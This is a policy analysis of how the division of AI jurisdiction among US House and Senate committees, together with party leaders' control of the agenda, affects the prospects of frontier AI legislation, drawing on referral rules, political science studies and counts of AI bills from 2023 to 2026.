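# Committee Fragmentation in the US Congress and the Prospects for Frontier AI Legislation

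## How a bill moves through committees in the US Congress

Both chambers of the US Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, leave most of the early work on a bill to committees. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it has the right to receive bills, hold hearings and report legislation, which means sending a bill on to the full chamber. Committee fragmentation is the division of one subject among several committees, none of which controls it. Artificial intelligence is divided in this way. *Staffer's Guide to AI Policy* (Tsalidis, 2025), a primer from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists eight Senate committees and seven House committees with a role in AI policy.

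Members of both parties want rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but Congress has passed none. In mid-September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), lawmakers had several bipartisan bills before them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks, with the Commerce Department in charge. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns. No bill had enough support to pass, and by late November none had received a floor vote.

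*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a New York Times report, blames committee leaders who compete for credit and control. But it also reports disagreements over mandatory testing and over whether federal rules should override state laws, and a president who has resisted broad regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that AI companies "can self-regulate." With the Speaker and the president opposed, a bill could fail even if a single committee had charge of the whole subject. To distinguish the effect of committee rivalry from that of policy opposition, one has to know at which stages committees can stop a bill and at which stages other people can.

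### From introduction to signature

Any member can introduce a bill. A clerk gives it a number, such as H.R. 9925 for Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, decides which committee receives the bill, a step called referral.

Most bills never leave committee. The committee's chair, a member of the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and whether to schedule a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who opposes a bill can block it without a vote by leaving it off the agenda. Even a willing chair may wait for a deal. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in September that his committee was working on a possible AI markup but questioned whether the parties could agree. In the House,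 218 members can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, though that usually means defying the Speaker.

After markup, the bill joins a queue that party leaders control. Since 1883, the House Rules Committee has proposed special orders, which are resolutions that set the time and terms for debating a particular bill and need only a simple majority. Supporters who lack a special order can move to suspend the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote. Bills can stall at this stage. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

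In the Senate, the majority leader decides which bills to call up. Floor time is short, which John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, gave in September as one reason he did not expect a vote on AI. Senators can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. They can do this on both the motion to take up a bill and the bill itself, so its supporters may need 60 votes twice. Neither party holds 60 seats, so a frontier AI law would almost certainly need votes from both.

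The two chambers must then pass identical text. They either appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to merge the two versions, or trade amendments until one chamber accepts the other's. The president signs the result or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. This must all happen within one two-year Congress. The current one ends on January 3, 2027, when every pending bill lapses and its sponsors have to start over.

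A veto point is any stage at which a person or body can stop a bill. Fragmentation can add veto points early in this process, and the number depends on the referral rules.

### How the rules divide subjects

House Rule X lists twenty standing committees and the subjects each one covers, and Senate Rule XXV does the same for sixteen. The headings are broad, and many are old. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014) traces most of Rule X to nineteenth- and twentieth-century precedents that Congress codified in 1946. Neither rule mentions artificial intelligence, so parliamentarians have to fit an AI bill under headings such as "interstate and foreign commerce generally" in the House or "standards and measurement" in the Senate.

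Committee jurisdictions overlapped long before AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* uses roads as its example. The Transportation Committee handles their construction, Appropriations handles annual spending on them, Ways and Means handles general tax revenue for them, and Energy and Commerce handles the safety of the cars that use them.

Where the written rules leave gaps, referrals depend on customary practice. Once a committee has received a certain kind of bill, later bills of that kind tend to go there too, even if the first referral was a mistake that nobody corrected. The parliamentarian may also consider which committee the sponsor sits on. If a bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to that law belong to the committee where it originated. The committee that writes the first frontier AI law will therefore probably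 have first claim on every revision of it. That gives chairs a reason to fight over the first referral, and perhaps to prefer no bill to a rival's bill.

The House and Senate handle overlapping committee jurisdictions differently. Before 1975, the House could not send a bill to more than one committee. A 1974 reform allowed multiple referral, and since 1995 House rules have required the Speaker to name a lead, or "primary", committee whenever a bill goes to several. In 2003 the House adopted an exception for extraordinary circumstances, which Speakers had used three times by 2020, always for Medicare drug coverage.

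The parliamentarian, acting for the Speaker, sends the whole bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and expects each to work only on that part. The Speaker rarely sets a deadline for the lead committee. Once the lead committee reports the bill, the others usually get a deadline, and any committee that misses it automatically loses the bill. So under the formal rules, the lead committee can kill a bill by doing nothing, while the others can mostly just delay or amend it.

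The Senate normally refers a bill to one committee. Oleszek (2021), in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*, explains that the bill goes to the committee whose subject predominates, which usually means the subject that takes up the most text. Any revenue provision, however short, sends the whole bill to the Finance Committee. Referral to two committees usually needs unanimous consent, so a single senator can block it. Since 1977, the party leaders have been able to propose such a referral by joint motion, but as of 2021 they seemed never to have done so.

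Senators can also bypass committees under Senate Rule XIV. By objecting at the right moment, a senator can put a new bill directly on the calendar of business, although the bill will probably still need the relevant committee's support to get attention on the floor.

Legislative jurisdiction is a committee's power to report bills, while oversight jurisdiction is its power to investigate by holding hearings and reviewing how agencies carry out the law. Committees interpret their oversight powers broadly, and the Congressional Research Service expects broader and more frequent overlaps in oversight than in legislative jurisdiction, though most open conflicts between committees concern the latter. A series of AI hearings is therefore little evidence that Congress is close to legislating, since a committee can question AI executives about a subject on which it has no power to report bills.

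### An invented example: a frontier AI bill in five parts

Suppose a member introduces a bill that would:

- require developers to submit frontier models for testing by a new office in the Commerce Department
- require them to report serious incidents to the government
- make them liable for certain harms
- tighten export controls on advanced AI chips
- restrict how the armed forces use AI

The table lists the committees that could claim each part, based on the subjects that House and Senate rules assign to them.

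| Part of the bill | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by a Commerce Department office | Energy and Commerce (interstate commerce); Science, Space, and Technology (if the office sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (interstate commerce, standards, technology policy) |
| Incident reporting | Energy and Commerce; Science (if the standards institute keeps the records); Homeland Security (if reports go to that department's cybersecurity staff) | Commerce; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
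| Liability | Judiciary (civil and criminal proceedings); Energy and Commerce (consumer protection) | Judiciary; Commerce (consumer products and services) |
| Chip export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |

That makes six House committees and five Senate committees with a claim to AI legislation. Tsalidis notes that Senate Commerce and House Science had each already approved bills to write a federal AI safety institute, or a similar body, into law. House Science had also approved a bill on AI incident reporting, and House Foreign Affairs one on export licenses for AI systems.

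An office in the Commerce Department administers export controls, but neither chamber assigns the subject to its commerce committee. The House moved it from its banking committee to Foreign Affairs in 1975, while the Senate still leaves it with Banking. Two offices in the same department would therefore answer to different committees, and the House and Senate negotiators on chip export controls would come from committees with different interests.

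In the House, the parliamentarian would probably name Energy and Commerce as the lead committee, because the main duties fall on companies engaged in interstate commerce. Small drafting changes could alter that. If the testing office sat inside the standards institute and the other parts were short, Science would have a good case for the lead. The lead committee's chair would be the first person able to stop the bill, by declining to schedule it. If the lead committee did report it, the other five could no longer hold it indefinitely, but their chairs would still have leverage. Chairs in that position often agree by letter to waive their turn, but they may want changes to the text first. House leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill that several of their own chairs oppose.

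In the Senate, a bill mostly about testing and reporting would go to Commerce alone, including its chapters on chips and the military. The chairs of Banking and Armed Services would not get to mark it up, and they could respond by helping to deny it the 60 votes it would need. If the sponsors paid for the testing office with a new tax on developers, the whole bill would go to Finance, which has no jurisdiction over any of the five original parts.

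A sponsor could avoid much of this by breaking the bill up. A bill that only tightened chip controls would need to go through one committee in each chamber. The limits on military AI could go into the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill that the two Armed Services committees write and to which members attach many other measures. Each piece would face fewer veto points than the whole. But Congress might pass the pieces that fall under one committee and never return to the duties on developers, which fall under several.

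### What counts as a comprehensive law

A comprehensive law is one statute that sets general duties for a whole domain, names a responsible agency and provides for enforcement. The invented bill would qualify if Congress passed it whole, because it would require developers to test and report, make an office in the Commerce Department responsible, and enforce those duties through liability. The chip controls alone would be a sectoral law, which covers one industry, one kind of data or one kind of harm. A statute that set up the testing office but made participation voluntary would not be comprehensive either, because it would impose no general duty.

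Congress has passed or tried to pass laws on several earlier subjects that raised similar problems, including privacy, cybersecurity, biotechnology, drug safety and stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). For each, one can ask which committees claimed the subject, what trigger (such as a disaster, a scandal, a state law or industry demand) turned a proposal into law, what passed, and whether it passed on its own or as part of a must-pass bill. The answers help test the turf explanation, because if Congress passed comprehensive laws on subjects that many committees shared, then shared jurisdiction alone cannot explain why it has not passed one on frontier AI.

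## What research has found about overlapping committee jurisdictions

Neither chamber's rules assign artificial intelligence to a committee, so committees compete for jurisdiction over it. Political scientists have studied such competition for decades, mainly by counting hearings and tracking bills after referral. Their findings give some idea of how much committee rivalry could contribute to Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI law.

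### How committees win a subject

*The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King 1994) distinguishes two kinds of jurisdiction. Statutory jurisdiction is the list of subjects that House and Senate rules assign to a committee. Common law jurisdiction comes from past bill referrals, which bind later ones much as court rulings bind later judges. When a bill fits no committee's list, the parliamentarian sends it to the committee whose existing subjects are closest, a test called "the weight of the bill." A former staff director told King that a committee that loses with the parliamentarians has "lost forever." Some committees employed staff known as "border cops" to guard their jurisdiction and look for new subjects to claim.

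To measure how much jurisdiction shifts this way, King examined 2,534 hearings that the House Commerce Committee (now called Energy and Commerce) held between 1947 and 1990. He sorted them into 221 topics and checked whether the written rules covered each one, counting doubtful cases as covered. Just after Congress codified jurisdictions in 1946, more than 90% of the committee's hearing activity on bills, measured in printed pages, concerned subjects in the rules. By 1974, more than a third concerned subjects outside them. Over the whole period, the committee received bills on 133 subjects that were new to it, about three a year. In 110 of those cases, the new subject came up alongside a bill on something the committee already controlled.

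A series of such precedents can extend a committee's jurisdiction far beyond its original subject. The Commerce Committee's early bills on shipping led to bills on quarantine at seaports, and in 1798 Congress created the Marine Hospital Service to oversee quarantines. The service later ran hospitals along rivers where steamboat boilers often exploded. When yellow fever and cholera spread later in the nineteenth century, it was the only federal health organization able to help. By 1900 the committee had broad jurisdiction over health, although the rules did not mention the subject until 1946.

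The House Commerce Committee gained jurisdiction over energy policy in only a few years. In 1975 it set up a Subcommittee on Energy and Power under John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, who held hearings on synthetic fuels, solar energy and a national energy strategy. No other committee controlled those subjects at the time. When reformers proposed a separate energy committee in 1980, Dingell and other chairs defeated the plan, and the House wrote Commerce's new energy subjects into its rules instead. House Judiciary may now be making a similar bid for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), by May 2026 Judiciary had a subcommittee whose name included courts, intellectual property, artificial intelligence and the internet.

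King concludes that formal reforms mostly codify jurisdictions that bill referrals have already established. Adler and Wilkerson's *Intended Consequences* (2008) later reopened the question of whether turf wars or collective reforms do more to shape jurisdictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committees*, the House has sometimes chosen to concentrate an issue in one committee and sometimes to leave it divided among several.

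King chose Commerce because people on Capitol Hill considered it the most expansive committee in the House, so three new subjects a year is probably well above the norm. Committees with narrow remits have fewer neighboring subjects to claim. But several committees have broad remits that border on AI, and King attributes fragmentation to many committees each claiming one piece of a larger issue.

### How an issue moves beyond its first committee

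Committees influence which problems get lawmakers' attention, a process called agenda setting, and their members are rarely a neutral sample of Congress. In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) followed several issues through committee hearings and found a marked bias in particular committees. They also found that a committee could lose its monopoly on an issue when people began to define it differently, because other committees then had grounds to claim it. Tobacco, for example, was long a farm issue, but once lawmakers came to see it as a health issue, committees with health jurisdiction could take it up.

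Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a general theory on such cases in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). For long periods, a small group of legislators, officials and interest groups controls a subject, and policy changes little. Opponents who keep losing in one committee look for a more receptive one. If they find one, its hearings bring in new witnesses and press coverage, which encourage more committees to take up the subject. Policy can then change a great deal in a short time before a new arrangement settles in. On this account, overlapping jurisdictions help people who want change by giving them more committees to approach.

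Committee chairs use hearings without a bill to claim future jurisdiction over new issues and to push reluctant rivals into acting, because the rules on jurisdiction are looser for these hearings. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995) found this in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, which analyzed all committee hearings from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. Lewallen (2018), in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures*, found that even a House select committee on climate, which had no power to report bills, could use hearings to draw attention to the issue. A hearing with AI executives may therefore be an attempt to win the right to write legislation later, or to embarrass another committee into writing it.

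Committees with the broadest jurisdictions are best placed to make such bids. *Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate 2006) studied 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology and found that committees with broader jurisdictions were more active on it than committees with narrow ones. The size of the effect varied widely, even within biotechnology, and Sheingate concluded that attention depends on how well an issue fits the existing committee structure. Biotechnology is probably the closest precedent for AI, because it was also a new technology that touched health, farming, commerce and research at once.

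Passing a law takes more than attention to a problem. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: recognized problems, specialists' policy proposals, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join all three. The window usually closes soon, and advocates without a finished proposal miss it. Kingdon therefore stresses "softening up," in which advocates circulate an idea for years until lawmakers find it familiar.

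Committees do much of that work. Jonathan Lewallen, a political scientist at the University of Tampa, argued in a 2021 Niskanen Center podcast interview, *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?*, that hearings on bills with no immediate prospects still have value because they show members what a bill contains and which groups would accept it. The bill might then pass three to six years later. Overlapping jurisdictions could help at this stage. *The Supply of Information and the Size of Government* (Jones, Baumgartner and de la Mare, 2005) explores the idea that competition among organizations with overlapping jurisdictions encourages them to produce more information about policy. But someone must eventually combine the work of several committees into one bill, ideally before an opportunity to pass it arises.

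### What happened to bills that went to several committees

The most direct test of the turf explanation compares bills sent to one committee with bills sent to more than one. *Multiple Referral and U.S. House Legislative Success in the 1990s* (Krutz and Cullison 2008) tracks all 2,649 House bills introduced between 1991 and 1998 on agriculture, the environment, education, health care and telecommunications. The parliamentarian sent 1,757 to a single committee and 892 to several, most often two or three. The table gives the share of all bills in each group that reached each stage.

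| Stage reached | One committee | Several committees |
|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Committee approval | about 10% | about 8% |
| Became law | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Bills referred to several committees got more hearings than bills referred to one, probably because any of the committees could hold a hearing. But they became law half as often. About 63 of the single-committee bills became law, compared with 16 of the others.

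These raw rates could mislead if, for example, members of the minority party sponsored more of the bills that went to several committees. Krutz and Cullison therefore used statistical models to control for whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, the sponsor's seniority, the number of cosponsors and how heavily the cosponsors came from one party. They analyzed each step separately, counting only bills that had cleared the previous one. They also split the period at 1995, when the House began to name a lead committee for each multiple referral. The second table shows the estimated effect of multiple referral on a bill's chance of clearing each step, in percentage points.

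| Step | 1991–94 | 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| From referral to a hearing | +8 | no significant difference |
| From a hearing to committee approval | −26 | no significant difference |
| From committee approval to House passage | −37 | −33 |

Once a bill had passed the House, multiple referral made no difference to whether it became law. That fits the Senate's practice of using multiple referral on fewer than 2% of bills. Referral to several committees therefore hurt a bill's chances only inside the House. Before 1995 it did so both in committee and on the floor, and afterwards only on the floor.

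Krutz and Cullison credit the lead-committee rule with more cooperation in committee, or at least less conflict. That is plausible, but Republicans took control of the House in the same month, after 40 years in the minority, and brought new chairs and stronger leaders. The data cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the change in party control. Krutz and Cullison also conclude that bills referred to several committees became more likely than others to get out of committee after 1995, but their model with controls supports only the weaker claim that these bills were no longer at a disadvantage.

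The floor penalty is the more robust result, since it is about the same size in both periods. It also has a clear mechanism. When several committees handle a bill, they may produce competing versions, and someone has to settle the differences before the House can debate it. If the chairs cannot agree, the Rules Committee must choose one version and perhaps allow the other as an amendment, which risks an open fight within the party. Leaders can avoid that fight by not scheduling the bill. However, the estimate is based on 248 bills that got out of committee, and only 99 of those date from 1995 or later.

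Accounting for committees beyond the second did not improve the model's predictions, but few bills in the sample went to more than three. The study therefore offers little guidance on a bill that six committees could claim, such as the invented example in the previous section. The sponsor's party mattered far more than referral for whether a bill got a hearing. Bills sponsored by majority members were more than 30 percentage points more likely to get one, compared with at most 8 points for bills referred to several committees.

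### How rivalry can change what a bill contains

Rival committees can also affect a bill's text before anyone votes on it. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (de Figueiredo, 2011) models a contest between an incumbent committee, which normally handles a subject, and a challenger that might introduce its own bill.

Members in the model want a policy close to what their voters prefer. They also want jurisdiction over the subject, because it brings influence over future bills and over the agency that carries them out. Writing a bill takes time and effort. If no challenger exists and the House cannot amend the incumbent's bill, the incumbent can propose its preferred policy, and the House will pass it as long as the median member prefers it to current law. If a challenger does exist, there is some probability, *p*, that the parliamentarian would send a rival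 bill to the challenger's committee, which would then gain influence over the subject. The incumbent can prevent this by moving its own bill toward the challenger's position until a rival bill is no longer worth the effort.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the bargaining works. Suppose possible policies run from 0 to 10. The incumbent wants 10 and the challenger wants 2. The challenger values control of the subject as much as a 3-point shift in policy, and the effort of writing a rival bill costs it the equivalent of 3 points. If the rival bill goes to the challenger's committee, the challenger gets both the policy and the turf, and otherwise the rival bill fails. A challenge is then worthwhile when

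*p* × (gap between the incumbent's bill and 2, plus 3) > 3.

If *p* is 0.2 and the incumbent proposes 10, the left side is 0.2 × 11, or 2.2, so the challenger stays out and the incumbent gets everything it wants. If *p* is 0.5, the left side is 5.5 and a challenge is worthwhile. The incumbent can prevent it by proposing 5, since 0.5 × (3 + 3) is exactly 3. The incumbent concedes because it loses 5 points of policy by doing so, while refusing would mean an even chance of losing 8 points plus the turf, an average loss of 5.5 if it also values the turf at 3.

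The model therefore predicts that a serious rival makes policy more moderate. It also predicts that members of a challenging committee may back a bill that is not their preferred policy because it would bring them jurisdiction. De Figueiredo expects the most eager challengers to be senior members, who already hold the positions that jurisdiction makes more powerful, and junior members in safe seats, who can expect to benefit for many years.

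De Figueiredo tested these ideas on a 1999 dispute over online databases. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* in 1991 that copyright does not protect facts themselves, and companies that ran online databases wanted more protection. eBay, for instance, had found a rival site, Bidder's Edge, copying about 80,000 of its pages a day. In January 1999 Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the House Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property, introduced the Collections of Information Antipiracy Act, which would have let database owners sue copiers for triple damages. A lobbyist who helped write the bill told de Figueiredo that its drafters had framed it as an amendment to the Sherman Antitrust Act so that it would be referred to the Judiciary Committee.

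Yahoo, Bloomberg, the US Chamber of Commerce and many universities opposed Coble's bill. After failing to get concessions from its supporters, opponents turned to Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House Commerce Committee. In May 1999 Bliley introduced the Consumer and Investor Access to Information Act, which would have banned only the sale of duplicate databases in competition with the originals and put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of enforcement. Because Bliley's committee oversaw the commission, that choice helped bring the bill to his committee and would have given it oversight of the law.

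De Figueiredo then looked at which members cosponsored each bill. Judiciary members were 34 percentage points more likely than the average House member to cosponsor Coble's bill, and Commerce members were 23 points more likely to cosponsor Bliley's. Members with many education workers in their districts tended not to cosponsor Coble's bill, which universities opposed, but they were no more likely than others to cosponsor Bliley's, which universities favored. De Figueiredo takes this as a sign that Bliley's cosponsors were seeking jurisdiction rather than responding to voters. Within Commerce, senior members were more likely to cosponsor Bliley's bill, as were junior members who had won their last elections by wide margins.

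The evidence for the second prediction is suggestive at best. Bliley's bill had only 18 cosponsors, which may be too few to reveal a link to university districts. Commerce members may also have sincerely preferred the bill, since they dealt with internet companies more often than Judiciary members did. Support for the first prediction is weaker still, because Judiciary never moderated its bill. De Figueiredo estimates that Coble faced only about a 9% chance that another committee would receive a competing bill, and argues that Judiciary therefore saw no reason to compromise. This is consistent with the model, but, as de Figueiredo acknowledges, it does not show that a bigger threat would have produced a compromise. Congress passed neither bill, so the rivalry did not produce a moderate law.

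The case does show why sponsors care which agency their bill puts in charge. The three frontier AI bills in the previous section each chose a different department. Whatever the sponsors' reasons, each choice strengthens a different committee's claim to handle the bill and oversee the resulting law. A dispute over which agency has the best engineers can therefore also be a dispute over committee jurisdiction, and outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart.

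### Whether committees still decide

All of this research treats committees as the place where members decide what happens to a bill. Other research suggests that committees have been losing that role to party leaders. If so, fragmentation may matter less than it did when King studied it.

Lewallen reports that committees hold fewer hearings on bills than in the 1980s and send a smaller share of bills to the floor. The number of substantive laws, which excludes measures such as post office names, has stayed about the same since the early 1980s, apart from a drop between 2011 and 2016. Lewallen attributes the decline in committee activity mainly to rule changes that gave party leaders more control of the agenda, including the 1995 rule that Krutz and Cullison praise. Before that rule, committees that shared a bill held hearings to show that they deserved to take charge of it. Once the Speaker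 could name the lead committee in advance, the others had less reason to hold hearings.

Both accounts of the rule could be right. It may have reduced conflict over the bills that committees took up, but also led them to take up fewer. In Krutz and Cullison's sample, the share of all bills that got a hearing fell from about 15% in 1991–94 to 13% in 1995–98. The fall is small, and the change of majority could explain it.

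The kind of hearing committees hold has also changed, especially in science and technology. *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020) coded 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010 by whether each dealt with a problem, an existing program or a proposed solution, such as a bill. Hearings on proposed solutions became less common in 12 of the 19 policy areas analyzed. Their share fell fastest in science and technology, by about 4 percentage points per two-year Congress. Over the same period, the share of science and technology hearings that presented more than one side rose, while the average number of witnesses did not change. The sample contains only 309 science and technology hearings, about 15 per Congress, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain.

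Committees also did not make up for this by watching agencies more closely, at least in one important case. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, studied the oversight hearings of House Energy and Commerce, the successor to King's committee, from 1969 to 2018. The committee's oversight fell substantially from the late 1980s, as its attention gradually shifted from what officials were doing to the policies under its jurisdiction.

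Lewallen and colleagues argue that members who learn less from committees rely more on party leaders to tell them what a bill would do, which hardens party divisions. Leaders can also pass a major law with little committee work when they want it badly enough. In 2017 Republican leaders took a rewrite of the tax code through both chambers in five weeks, and no committee held a hearing on the bill that became law. Committee rivalry could not have stopped that bill because it had the backing of the president and of both chambers' leaders. Frontier AI legislation had neither in 2026.

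Giving AI to a single committee should help if committee rivalry is the main obstacle, but if leaders' priorities are, that committee would mostly produce bills that wait for floor time. Krutz and Cullison's results suggest that the two obstacles interact, because multiple referral did its most lasting damage on the floor, where leaders control the schedule. When committees disagree about a bill, a Speaker who is lukewarm about it has an easy reason not to schedule it, while a Speaker who wants it can set deadlines and make the chairs settle. Committee rivalry is therefore likely to matter most for bills that leaders neither strongly support nor strongly oppose.

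### What this predicts for a new technology

The research predicts that a technology many committees can claim will get a lot of attention and many bills, but few laws. Committees with broad jurisdictions will hold hearings early, partly to establish a claim. Members will introduce bills drafted to suit their own committees, and more of those bills than usual will get hearings. Most will then stall before reaching the floor or once they get there.

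Few bills would become law even without fragmentation. At the rates of the 1990s, about seven of every 200 bills sent to one committee would become law, or about one in 28, compared with three or four of every 200 sent to several. These averages include many minor bills that their sponsors never expected to pass, so a bill with strong backers in both parties should do better, whether it goes to one committee or several.

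It is also unclear how much fragmentation contributes to the gap between the two groups. Bills go to several committees because they cover several subjects, and broad bills on difficult subjects would be hard to pass under any committee system. Krutz and Cullison did not control for how difficult a bill's subject was. Agriculture and education bills, which mostly went to one committee, were in quieter policy areas than health and environment bills, which often went to several. The parliamentarians may also widen the gap by sending bills that are unlikely to pass to several committees. King notes that in the Congress of 1983–84, 7.2% of bills that went to several committees at once passed the House, against nearly 17% of those that went to one. A parliamentarian told King that many of the former were "dead on arrival anyway," so there was no harm in giving every committee a share.

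A better test would compare the same bill with and without a rival committee, and the database dispute comes close. In 1998 the House passed an earlier, nearly identical version of Coble's bill by voice vote, with no challenge from Commerce. In 1999, with Bliley's bill in competition, Coble's stalled. But opponents in industry and the universities had also organized by then. They already disliked the bill, and by persuading Bliley to act they gained a way to block it through Commerce.

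Fragmentation could also do more harm than these counts suggest. If a sponsor narrows a bill to fit one committee's jurisdiction and it passes, it counts as a success for single referral, even though Congress has passed a sectoral law instead of a comprehensive one. Researchers can't tell from bill counts how often this happens, but they can sometimes find out by following legislation on one subject over many years.

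## AI bills in Congress from 2023 to August 2026

Members of Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). By one count, the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, had 365 such bills, of which four passed. The pace has not slowed since. In *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) list 34 new technology bills for that month alone, about two-thirds of them on AI.

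### How many bills, and how many laws

In a poster titled *Why Is There No AI Safety Law in the United States?*, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin found only 150 AI bills between 2017 and August 2025, fewer than half of the 365 even though their period was four times as long. Totals differ mainly because researchers disagree about what an AI bill is. A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" catches defense and health bills that mention it in one clause, while a hand-picked list keeps only bills whose main subject is AI. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) also included automated decision systems and counted 1,804 state and federal bills for 2023 to April 2025. Lists also differ in whether they count identical House and Senate bills once or twice.

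Counts of laws differ even more. Khan and colleagues found three AI laws. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selected list, listed one as of August 3, 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 between 2016 and 2025, more than in any other G20 country. Stanford counts a large law with several AI provisions as one AI law, so its total probably includes annual defense bills that the narrower lists leave out.

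In the 118th Congress, 1.1% of AI bills became law (four of 365), compared with about 1.7% of all bills (274 of more than 16,000). At the general rate, about six AI bills would have become law, and a difference of two could easily be chance. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, gives a higher general rate of 3.3% for the same Congress, but seems to define success more loosely. For 2025 alone, Rogers counts 274 successful bills out of 11,815, the same as the number of laws the 118th Congress enacted in two years.

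Even a precise comparison of AI bills with all bills would have limits. The total for all bills includes those that rename post offices, which pass easily, and the comparison would miss AI proposals that became law as part of larger bills. It can show only that AI bills usually fail, as nearly all bills do.

Khan and colleagues also recorded where the 150 bills stopped: 89 stalled in committee, 26 had no action after introduction, 14 expired, and 13 reached a chamber's calendar but got no vote. The poster reports that 4.23% of AI bills reached a final outcome, against 6.25% of all bills, but the counts it gives (three passed and one voted down) come to 2.7%. They also found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The number of sponsors was the only one of 12 predictors with a clear statistical link, in a sample of 150, so the result may well be due to chance.

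The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* estimates that AI touches the jurisdiction of more than two dozen committees. There seems to be no full count of AI bills by committee for the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, but the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, records referrals for a selection of bills. The first 12 bills listed went to ten committees.

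| Committee | Bills received |
|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | 3 |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | 3 |
| Senate Judiciary | 1 |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | 2 |
| House Energy and Commerce | 2 |
| House Judiciary | 2 |
| House Ways and Means | 2 |
| House Agriculture | 1 |
| House Education and Workforce | 1 |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | 1 |

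Eleven of the 12 bills went to a single committee. The exception, Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act, written with Jay Obernolte, went to seven. It combines standards for testing AI, a national computing resource for researchers, rules on deepfakes, whistleblower protections and a tax credit for training workers. The financial news site PYMNTS (2026) described it as something of a placeholder for the next Congress, because several committees would each have to vote on their part and little time remained. Twelve bills are too few to estimate proportions, but they suggest that members mostly avoid multiple referral by writing bills that fit one committee.

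### The forums, the roadmap and the House task force

Committees took up AI quickly after ChatGPT made it a public issue in late 2022. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counts at least ten AI hearings in eight committees or subcommittees between March and early July 2023. Stanford HAI counts 18 witnesses at AI hearings in 2022 and 131 in 2023. At the best-known hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework built around licensing that September. But a licensing agency for commercial products would more naturally fall under the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction than Judiciary's.

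Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, held nine "AI Insight Forums" that were closed to the press. Senators listened and submitted written questions. The first forum brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and union and civil rights leaders. A later one covered alignment and "doomsday scenarios".

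The four senators published the result in May 2024 as a roadmap. It called for raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year and encouraged "relevant committees" to consider legislation on many topics, including how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Schumer had bypassed the committees to teach senators about AI, but the roadmap did not contain a bill and returned the drafting to the committees.

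Other senators were already working on catastrophic risk. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for overseeing frontier models that could help someone make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. They left open whether oversight should go to an existing department, a new agency or a body drawn from several agencies. The four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill in December 2024, two weeks before the Congress ended and Romney retired.

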